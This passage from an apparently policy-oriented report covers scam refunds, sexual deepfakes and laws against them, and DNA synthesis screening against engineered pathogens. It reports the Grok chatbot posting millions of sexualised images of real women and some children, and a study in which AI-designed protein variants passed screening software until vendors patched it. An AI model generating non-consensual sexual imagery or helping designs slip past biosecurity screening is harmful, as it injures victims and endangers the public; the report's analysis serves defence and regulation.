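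In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule. People can't become careless because of a refund they have never heard of, so the objection that refunds make people careless hasn't been properly tested. The number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly in low-value scams such as fake sales of goods. Careless buyers may partly explain the rise, but some evidence also suggests that criminals were getting victims to make several small payments instead of one large one.

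People will still have reasons to be careful even when more of them know about the rule. In the regulator's survey, 85% of victims reported long-term effects, and a refund doesn't remove the shame or distress of being deceived. Customers also risk losing £100, or all the money they sent if the bank decides they were careless.

Banks faced moral hazard too, because a bank that paid nothing when its accounts received stolen money had little financial reason to examine those accounts closely. If the rule makes customers slightly less careful but banks much more careful, fraud will still fall, and the first year's figures are consistent with that.

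### Making telecoms and platforms pay

Banks usually become involved in a scam only at the end. Frontier Economics cites a regulator's figures that 69% of cases and 30% of losses begin on online platforms, while calls and texts account for 12% of cases and 31% of losses. Under the British rule, platforms and phone companies pay nothing towards refunds. Calabresi's principle is that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. By that principle, platforms and phone companies should arguably pay for scams they could easily have blocked, such as those that start with a fake advert.

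Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, sets specific duties for banks and phone companies, such as alerting customers to transactions and filtering scam texts. A bank that has neglected its duties bears the victim's loss. If only the phone company has neglected its duties, it pays instead. If neither has, the victim gets nothing under the framework. The framework covers phishing that leads to unauthorised payments, so it wouldn't help someone like the teacher, who sent the money herself.

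Australia's parliament passed a broader law, the Scams Prevention Framework, in 2025. It lets the government require banks, phone companies and online platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with heavy fines for companies that fail to do so. Victims can seek compensation from a company that has broken its duties. British victims have a simpler claim because they don't need to show that any company was at fault. But the British rule gives a social network no financial reason to remove the advert that started the scam.

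## Sexual deepfakes: criminal law, takedown duties and image matching

A sexual deepfake is an image or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act that never happened. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* recounts reports that emerged in October 2023 of American high school students turning ordinary pictures of their classmates into explicit ones. One victim, who was 14 at the time, later testified to Congress.

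Making a sexual deepfake is the use stage of the causal chain. The maker then shares the image, and the impact grows as other people copy it and pass it on. The victim may lose friends or a job, or spend years wondering who has seen it. Remedies can do less here than after a scam, because a bank can refund stolen money in full but nobody can make people forget an image they have seen.

### When the harm begins

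Suppose a boy makes a fake nude of a classmate on Monday and tries to post it on Friday, but the website blocks the upload. If publication is the initial harm, the block is a successful defence and the girl is unharmed. But Bernardi and colleagues also count a violation of someone's rights as an initial harm. On that view, the boy arguably harmed her on Monday, even if she never finds out, and the block is a remedy that limits further harm.

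Whether the harm lies in creating a sexual deepfake or in publishing it affects who can prevent it. If creation is the harm, a defence has to work between the request and the finished picture, when almost nothing outside the AI tool can act. That leaves avoidance, such as penalties that discourage people from making these images, and controls on the tools. If publication is the harm, websites, schools and the police can also step in.

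American federal law mostly punishes the publication of sexual deepfakes, while a new European ban targets the tools that make them. There is a good reason to concentrate on publication, because a picture that stays on one phone does much less damage than one that a whole school has seen. But the maker can still use an unpublished picture for blackmail, or post it years later.

### The crimes in the TAKE IT DOWN Act

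The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) became law on 19 May 2025. It covers both real intimate images and deepfakes, which it calls "digital forgeries". The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the criminal provisions took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare for their new duties.

It is now a federal crime to knowingly publish a digital forgery of an identifiable adult online if four conditions hold:

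- The person did not consent to the publication.
- The person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- The image does not show a matter of public concern.
- The publisher meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

If the victim is under 18, prosecutors must instead prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish a forgery in order to extort, intimidate or distress someone carries up to 18 months in prison if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a child. Courts must also order offenders to compensate their victims and give up any proceeds. The law exempts police work, medical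 treatment and people who pass on an image in good faith to report it.

The Act does not make it a crime to create an image and keep it, although other laws on child sexual abuse material may apply. It defines a digital forgery as an image that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. That may leave out crude fakes, which can still humiliate someone. According to Beck, the victim in the first case to end in a conviction could tell that some of the images weren't real because they looked glossy and mismatched. The defendant pleaded guilty, so the case did not test the definition at trial.

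### The 48-hour removal duty

Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to offer a clear way to request the removal of an intimate image. The victim, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request with contact details, enough information to find the image, and a short statement that they believe in good faith that the image is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

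The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host what their users post, and to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It does not apply to email, broadband providers or sites that mostly publish their own material. Search engines don't obviously fit the definition either, although an employer or a new partner might find the image by searching for the victim's name.

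The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. A platform that breaks it could pay up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The agency normally has little power over non-profits, but the Act lets it enforce this duty against them.

Removing an image after publication is a remedy whichever event counts as the initial harm, and its value depends on speed. If the number of copies doubles every 12 hours, for example, one copy becomes 16 by the end of the 48 hours allowed for removal, and the victim has to send a separate request to every site where a copy appears. That period starts only when the victim sends a request, which may be long after the first upload.

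### Prosecutions and seizures

James Strahler, an Ohio man, was the first person convicted under the Act. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. In September a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison, 404 Media reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The forgery charge carries at most two years when the victim is an adult, so most of that sentence must be for the other crimes.

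Strahler's case suggests that penalties may not work well as avoidance. Beck reports that Strahler had already been arrested once and ordered by a court to leave his first victim alone when he resumed the harassment in April 2025. By then he was targeting several women and their mothers. He also threatened to send out fakes unless the women gave him real nude pictures. Penalties may discourage people who act on impulse and have something to lose, such as students, more effectively, but three known federal prosecutions by July 2026 are too few to show this.

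Prosecutors in New York charged the other two defendants in May. Both are accused of posting on a large scale. One allegedly published fakes of politicians, actresses and musicians on a page with at least 2.1 million visits. The other, aged 20, allegedly posted about 113 albums showing at least 50 victims, including pictures altered from a high school yearbook. Beck doubts that the Act will do as much about isolated images that circulate among a few people. Experts told Michigan Public, in *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), that such cases are increasingly difficult to prosecute.

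Investigators can have a wider effect by seizing a website, which takes down every picture on it at once, including those whose victims never knew about them. Users can still move elsewhere with the copies they have saved. In June 2026, after a tip from the Italian authorities, the US government seized two sites that hosted fakes of famous women, and French police arrested a man suspected of helping to run them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) announced two more seizures in October, over child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

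### FTC enforcement and the missing removal figures

The FTC has mostly used warnings so far. Before the removal duty took effect, it wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. When the duty took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms. It then warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which produce fake nudes from ordinary photos. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still explained how to complain. The agency does not seem to have sued any platform under the Act by then.

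The removal duty is a poor fit for nudify tools. If a tool gives the picture only to the customer who ordered it, the victim doesn't know there is anything to report.

It is also unclear how many images platforms have removed. The Act doesn't require them to publish figures. In May, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asked them to report how many requests they receive, how many they reject, how long removal takes and how often they restore images removed by mistake. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the 48-hour rule is working.

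The best available measurement of how a platform responds to takedown requests predates the legal duty to remove such images. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported half through its non-consensual nudity form and half through its copyright form. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks.

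Copyright law gives platforms a strong financial reason to act on complaints, but in 2024 no federal law did the same for complaints about non-consensual nudity. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) presents the study as evidence that legal pressure matters. The study covers only one platform and 50 images, but a gap between 100% and 0% is unlikely to be due to chance. The study also shows that a 48-hour deadline is technically feasible for a large platform. Copyright is no substitute for the new duty, because the rights to a photo usually belong to whoever took it, who may not be the person in it.

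### How hash matching works

Removing one post achieves little if someone uploads the same picture an hour later. Platforms therefore use hashes, short strings of digits that a program calculates from an image to identify it, like a fingerprint. When a user uploads a picture, the platform compares its hash with a list of hashes of known abusive images and can block a match or send it to a moderator. The list contains only hashes, so the platform doesn't have to keep the images.

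An ordinary "cryptographic" hash finds only exact duplicates, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different result. A perceptual hash can also find slightly altered copies, because it records the picture's coarse pattern of light and dark as a series of ones and zeros. PDQ, a method that Meta developed and released for anyone to use, produces 256 of these digits. A copy saved at lower quality might differ from the original in a handful of digits, while two unrelated pictures differ in about 128. The software counts two pictures as a match if they differ in no more than about 30.

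That threshold leaves a wide margin against chance matches. If the digits of unrelated pictures behaved like coin tosses, the number of differences would have a standard deviation of 8, so a chance match would be about 12 standard deviations from the average. Real pictures are less random, so false matches sometimes happen, for example between pictures with large plain areas.

Victims can use the same technique before an image has spread. The British charity SWGfL, whose article *The Take It Down Act Comes into Force* calls the American law a landmark, runs a free service called StopNCII. The victim selects the image on their own phone or computer, which calculates the hash and sends only that to the service, so the victim doesn't have to send the picture to another stranger. Participating platforms can then look for matches. If publication is the initial harm, matching serves as defence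 when it blocks the first upload and as a remedy when it blocks later copies.

A perceptual hash can miss a copy that someone has cropped, mirrored or covered with text, because the pattern of light and dark has changed too much. A looser threshold would catch more of these copies but also block more innocent pictures. AI creates a harder problem because a second fake of the same woman in a different pose is a new image with an unrelated hash, and a user can make dozens in an afternoon. Techdirt points out that victims may struggle to keep up, since they or their representatives have to report each one.

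The legal duty covers only identical copies that the platform knows about, though image matching can find more. The FTC advises platforms to use hashing so that removed images don't reappear, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). A source told Indicator for *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* that Meta was the first company to use hashing against non-consensual images of adults. But Indicator adds that many fakes circulate through disappearing messages in private groups, where victims can't see them, or on sites that are unlikely to make a serious effort to remove them.

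### Grok in January 2026

The largest known episode began in the last days of 2025 on X, which, like its chatbot Grok, belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI. Users asked Grok to alter photos of real women and children to show them in bikinis or sexual poses, and the chatbot's account posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

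Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked some of the results by hand. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed about another 20,000.

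| Who estimated | What they counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | sexualised images of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million in 9 days |
| CCDH | sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | people in minimal clothing | 53% | no total |

The results are closer than they look. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, so about 43% of all images appeared to show women in minimal clothing, which nearly matches the figure from Conger and colleagues. CCDH used a broader definition. It also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

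All three methods sort pictures by what they show, so they can't tell whether the person pictured objected to the image or asked for it. Many of the images were also less explicit than the usual sexual deepfake, but the scale was new. Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest deepfake forums hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. People had to seek out that forum, whereas Grok's pictures often appeared in public under the victim's own post.

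X and its owner responded in steps over about two weeks.

| Date | Response | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|
| By 3 January | Grok's account admits "lapses in safeguards" | none |
| Early January | X warns that it will treat illegal prompts like illegal uploads | avoidance |
| 8 January | X limits Grok's image-making on the site to paying users | diffusion control |
| 14 January | X stops Grok's account from showing real people in revealing clothing | capability control |

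Fatimah (2026) quotes the admission in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. It came from the chatbot's account, so it's unclear whether anyone at xAI wrote it. The warning to users appears in TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour*. Conger and colleagues found that the number of images fell significantly after the 8 January limit. After the next restriction, Grok largely ignored requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

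At least seven countries, including Britain, France, India and the United States, opened investigations. These may have pushed X to act, but X was also facing public outrage, and there is no evidence of which mattered more. Removing the images took longer. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still available on X on 15 January, and that direct links still worked for some images whose posts were gone.

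The American removal duty was not yet in force, and it would have helped few of the victims. Techdirt notes that pictures in bikinis or underwear don't meet the Act's definition of an intimate image. Even for images that do, platforms have 48 hours to act on a request, and at CCDH's estimate of 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would have made another 547,000 in that time. Hash matching would have found copies of known pictures but not new ones. Restrictions on Grok did the most to reduce the number of new images, and they worked quickly because one company controlled the model, the account that posted the pictures and the site where they appeared.

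Over the following months, police arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from X, according to Masnick's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). Victims sued xAI, and xAI sued one of the users. Liability for such images affects a developer's incentives in the same way that Britain's refund rule affects those of banks. If xAI had to pay for each image, it would have a stronger reason to test its safeguards before releasing a feature.

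### The European ban on nudification apps

The European Union has banned AI "nudification" apps since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, added the ban to the EU's AI Act.

This ban controls a product, whereas the American removal duty deals with what people do with the pictures. The ban acts before anyone has made an image, so it can prevent private pictures that no victim would ever find, and it spares victims the work of finding and reporting images. This is a large advantage for anyone who regards creation as the initial harm. But the ban can't help a woman whose picture is already online, so Europe still needs removal and support for victims.

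A ban also has to be enforced against the tools, which is easier when they come from an app store or a large company than when they are anonymous websites abroad or open-weight models on someone's own computer. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and used over 100 web-based models, so blocking any one of them would hardly have slowed him down. The ban could still stop many people who would use an app they saw advertised but wouldn't search hard for one. *Sexualized images on X*, an article by Marsh for the research group AlgorithmWatch, describes posts on X that invite readers to see a neighbour or acquaintance without clothes. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 such apps from their stores. It is too early to say how much the European ban has achieved.

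In the United States, Minnesota passed a similar law in 2026 banning nudification technology, and xAI sued to block it as a violation of free speech. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the apps and Musk but agrees with xAI about the law, which he calls far too broad. A narrower ban on tools whose main purpose is to undress real people would be easier to defend, but it might not cover a general chatbot like Grok.

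### Fast removal and free speech

Critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act mostly accept that non-consensual images do serious harm. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls them "a serious and gendered harm" and the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Critics fear that platforms will take down lawful pictures because that is safer than checking them.

Platforms do have an incentive to remove images without checking requests closely. Suppose a platform thinks there is a 2% chance that a request is valid. Ignoring it risks a penalty of $53,088, so the expected cost is about $1,060, while removing the image costs almost nothing. The Act also protects platforms from lawsuits over images they remove in good faith, even if the images were legal. This calculation exaggerates the danger to platforms, because the FTC will not pursue every case and the Act penalises only a failure to "reasonably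 comply". But a company that handles thousands of requests may well decide not to examine each one closely.

Techdirt notes that the Act gives people whose pictures are removed no right to appeal and sets no penalty for sending false requests. American copyright law has both safeguards, at least on paper. Without them, someone could use a false request to take down a rival's advertising, a news photo or a sex worker's lawful pictures. Techdirt also warns of political pressure, reporting that President Donald Trump vowed to use the Act against unflattering speech and that the FTC's leaders have pursued an agenda hostile to pornography and to gay and transgender people.

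Supporters can point to the experiment on X, where the platform left up every image that the researchers reported under its own nudity policy. Intimate images are also a narrower category than defamation or misinformation. A moderator can quickly reject a request to remove a photo of a politician at a podium, because it clearly isn't an intimate image. Consent is much harder to judge, because a consensual nude and a non-consensual one may look the same. Lawful adult material is therefore at greater risk of wrongful removal than political speech in general.

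Wrongly removing a lawful picture is also easier to correct than leaving an abusive one up. The platform can restore the lawful picture a week later with limited damage, but it can't recall an abusive one that people have already saved. This is a good argument for hiding a reported image quickly, but not for denying an appeal, since the platform could hide the picture first and then hear from the person who posted it. Penalties for deliberately false requests would also do little harm to genuine victims, provided an honest mistake carried no risk. In Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law*, Becca Branum argues that wrongful removals would also damage trust in the system that victims depend on, and urges companies to use data on complaints to make fewer mistakes. Until platforms publish those data, both sides can only guess at the size of the problem.

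### What victims need after removal

Much of the harm continues after a platform deletes the image. McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse in Britain, Australia and New Zealand for *"It's Torture for the Soul"* (2021). Many described a break between their lives before and after the abuse, and a constant fear that the images would resurface. Some withdrew from friends or stopped using the internet. Most of these cases involved real images rather than AI fakes, but a convincing fake can cause the same fear, since strangers can't tell it from a real image.

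In a companion article, Rackley and colleagues (2021) argue that victims need help to "reclaim control", and that criminal law alone can't provide it. They call for a body with public and industry funding to coordinate support and removal, and for better responses from police, employers, universities and schools. For a teenager whose classmates have shared a fake, a headteacher who acts the same day may matter more than a federal prosecution two years later. The research describes what victims lack better than it compares remedies. It would be useful to test, for example, whether a dedicated caseworker reduces distress or helps people return to work.

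Techdirt, citing research on AI-generated abuse, says victims also need relief from the fear that the images will appear whenever someone looks up their name. Removing pages from search results helps even when the hosting site refuses to cooperate, and Google and Microsoft both accept removal requests. Ongoing hash matching can also spare victims from searching for copies of their own abuse.

Remedy also includes compensation, but the Act's compensation orders depend on a criminal conviction, which few victims will get. NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for the Act, supports a further bill in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*. This bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue people who distribute sexual deepfakes of them or threaten to do so. A lawsuit requires less proof than a prosecution, but the victim has to identify the offender and find a lawyer,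 and an offender who is a teenage classmate is unlikely to have much money.

When official help is slow, victims may turn to private firms. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) sued the operator of a paid service for victims of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to release intimate images. The FTC alleges that the operator misled customers into believing the service would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court has temporarily halted the business.

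## Engineered pathogens: screening DNA orders and preparing for outbreaks

A pathogen is a virus, bacterium or other agent that causes disease. Governments have feared for decades that someone might make or alter one as a weapon. AI adds to that fear because a model that helps scientists design vaccines could also help someone create such a weapon. In October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

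Here the use is making and releasing a pathogen with an AI model's help. If the initial harm is an outbreak that spreads beyond the first few people, then controlling laboratory materials is avoidance, finding and containing the first cases is defence, and treating people in a full epidemic is remedy. If the first infection counts as the initial harm, almost everything after it is remedy.

### Why information isn't enough

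A phishing gang needs little more than a computer, but a biological attacker also needs materials, laboratory equipment, practical skill and time to work unnoticed. Society can make each of these harder to get without changing the AI model.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much this matters. It had plenty of money and members with scientific training, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. The cult later murdered people with nerve gas.

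That history is less comforting now, because advice from an AI model might make up for some of the skill the cult lacked. Britain's AI Security Institute has found that models are better at answering biology questions than at completing a whole design task, EconoTimes reports. But models are improving quickly, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) warns that automated laboratories add to the risk. Skill is therefore a weaker barrier than it used to be. The need to obtain physical materials is a stronger barrier than skill, because advice can't supply them.

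Synthetic DNA is the material that has received the most attention. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA online from companies that make it and ship it to them. In 2006 a US government advisory board recommended focusing on this step, where a sequence on a computer becomes physical genetic material. Ordering DNA isn't the only route to a dangerous pathogen, so even perfect control of orders would leave some risk.

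### How suppliers check customers and orders

A careful supplier uses software to compare the ordered sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and verifies that the customer is a real person at a real institution with a legitimate reason for the order. If the software flags a sequence, a specialist reviews it and may ask the customer for more information. The supplier can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities.

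Both checks are necessary because many flagged orders are legitimate. A team working on a vaccine, for example, may need part of the virus it targets. Blocking every match would stop that work, but checking the customer allows the provider to fill the team's order.

Suppliers began checking orders in the late 2000s, after embarrassing lapses such as the 2006 sale of a smallpox DNA fragment without proper vetting. Several formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow common screening rules. But membership is voluntary, and a supplier that skips the checks can offer lower prices and faster delivery.

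Some laboratories now have benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA on the premises. Checks on mail-order DNA don't cover what these machines make, so either the machine has to screen each sequence or its manufacturer has to vet buyers.

### American rules from 2024 to now

The US health department issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) would require researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025 and a stricter one in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

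The framework rested on President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked on returning to office in 2025. On 5 May 2025 Trump signed a separate order on biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, with stronger enforcement, but they took 18 months. The change of president had made the rules uncertain, although both administrations wanted screening.

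The White House published the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026, and it will take full effect in October 2027. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the main change is that suppliers will no longer mostly vouch for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will set standards for screening services and test whether the services meet them.

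NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy's other requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening service has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

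These penalties give universities a strong reason to comply, but they don't affect buyers who don't want federal grants. The policy doesn't cover the estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens that has no federal funding.

NIST also has much to do in under a year, and its duties depend on "the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the money will come, though he considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. His comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting by the journal *Science*.

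### How much of the market remains uncovered

Other governments have mostly got as far as guidance or draft laws.

| Place | Measure | Who it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy, November 2026 | Researchers with federal life-science funding | Full effect in October 2027 |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
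| United Kingdom | Guidance, October 2024 | All suppliers and users, voluntarily | Ministers considering a law |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | All suppliers | Stalled over its rules on genetic modification |

The European proposal is the broadest of these and would allow fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. Health ministers first debated it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that British ministers are considering whether to write screening into existing law.

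Mehta and Hopkins use an estimate that American buyers account for 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. The new policy therefore directly covers less than 40% of purchases, and probably much less, because drug companies are among the largest customers and many pay with their own money. Its indirect reach could be wider, since foreign suppliers must meet American requirements to sell in the United States. Mehta and Hopkins think these requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That estimate fits a law covering every sale better than it fits the present policy, which allows suppliers to screen only orders from grant-holders.

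Coverage looks worse when counted by supplier. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without announcing it, and the 69 include some of the largest firms, so the share of orders screened must be well above 10%. But an attacker needs only one careless supplier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), written for the funder Sentinel Bio, sets a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030.

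A supplier with a screening programme can still fail to stop a bad order. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested, sent worrying material to a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. This result is the best evidence for having NIST test the system instead of accepting suppliers' assurances.

Many in the industry want the law to require screening. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes. Firms that already pay for checks have a selfish reason to support a law, because their competitors would have to pay too, but it would still close a real gap. Two bipartisan bills in Congress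 would require screening, but neither had passed by mid-November.

Cost is a poor reason to delay a screening requirement. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from AEI, an American think tank that usually favours light regulation, argues that a universal requirement would spread costs over more orders and stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. As a rough illustration, suppose screening adds 2% to the price of all synthetic DNA. In a market worth about $6 billion a year, that is $120 million a year. If a pandemic costs the world $12 trillion, roughly the International Monetary Fund's estimate of the output lost to COVID-19, screening pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a pandemic by 1 in 100,000. Nobody could measure a change that small, so the case for screening depends on its low price and on a judgement that the risk is real.

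### A gap in the software, and a fix

Screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, but AI tools can now design new proteins. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether the software could detect threats designed with these tools. Their work is an unusually useful example of adaptation because it went through every step of the cycle that Bernardi and colleagues describe.

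According to heise online's *Study*, the team first looked for the risk by using freely available AI to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins on a computer. When the team submitted them to four screening systems, thousands passed undetected.

The team then responded by working with the makers of the software, who updated it. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences but still missed 3%, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. The vendors put the fix into use, which completed the third step.

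Horvitz (2026) gave the four patched tools a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two did well without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. Horvitz still considers it urgent to develop other methods, because sequence-based screening may not keep pace with AI design. He is Microsoft's chief scientific officer and worked on the first study, so an outside team should repeat the test.

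The fix was faster and less complicated than most of the software repairs in Project Glasswing because a few vendors could protect all their customers at once and had strong reasons to cooperate.

The 97% figure is weak evidence of how likely an attack is to succeed. The team never made the proteins, so no one knows how many of the variants would have worked. If most wouldn't have, the original gap was less dangerous than it looked. The variants also resembled threats that scientists already know, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considers predicting entirely new ones a major future challenge. A single protein can't spread from person to person as a virus can, so the result bears only indirectly on pandemics. Better software also helps only if suppliers run it.

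### Finding an outbreak early

If avoidance fails, the first step is to detect the outbreak. Doctors usually discover a new disease when several patients have similar symptoms that standard tests can't explain. By then, each patient may have infected others.

Two kinds of monitoring can give an earlier warning. Wastewater monitoring tests sewage for genetic traces of pathogens. It covers everyone who uses a toilet, including people who feel well or never see a doctor, but it can't identify who is ill, and the traces from a handful of cases in a large city may be too diluted to detect. Genomic monitoring reads the genetic material in samples from patients or sewage. In its broadest form, metagenomics, the laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one suspected pathogen. Metagenomics is therefore better for detecting an engineered pathogen, for which no standard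 test may exist.

Britain has begun to build such a system. The UK government's 2026 progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy*, describes a winter pilot of metagenomic monitoring and a "Biothreats Radar" that gives 14 departments and agencies a shared picture of outbreaks. The government also ran its first computer-based exercise in recognising genetically engineered pathogens. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* has urged ministers to monitor wastewater at airports, where a disease from abroad might show up first.

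Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every week, finding an outbreak two weeks sooner means responding when there are a quarter as many cases. But a warning only helps if officials act on it, and they may hesitate to close an airport because of an unusual wastewater reading.

### Masks, vaccines and the speed of COVID-19

COVID-19 is the best recent guide to how quickly the rest of the response can follow. China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019, and scientists published the virus's genome 11 days later. Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March 2020. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the genome appeared. By then, countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths.

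Designing the vaccine was therefore a tiny part of the delay, and most of the time went on trials, manufacturing and approval. AI that designs vaccines faster will save little time unless it also speeds up those steps, or unless scientists develop vaccines for whole families of viruses and do much of the testing before an outbreak. The British progress report describes an AI-designed vaccine from Cambridge that takes the second approach, starting with coronaviruses.

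The 100 Days Mission is an international goal to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. For COVID-19, that deadline would have been 20 April 2020, when the world had recorded about 170,000 deaths. Vaccines ready by then could not have prevented all the later deaths, because making and delivering billions of doses would have taken months more.

Whether 100 days is fast enough depends on how much other measures slow the disease in the meantime. The table illustrates this for an outbreak that starts with 100 infections.

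| Infections double every | After 100 days | After 326 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 million | more than the world's population |
| 14 days | 14,000 | 1 billion |
| 28 days | 1,200 | 320,000 |

Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour, so the largest figures are too high, but they still show the value of slowing the disease before a vaccine arrives. If nothing slows it, a vaccine that arrives in 100 days comes too late for 2 million people. Masks, testing and isolation could keep that number in the thousands. If those measures fail, the vaccine mainly protects people who have not yet been infected.

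This remedy can still save many lives. Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use.

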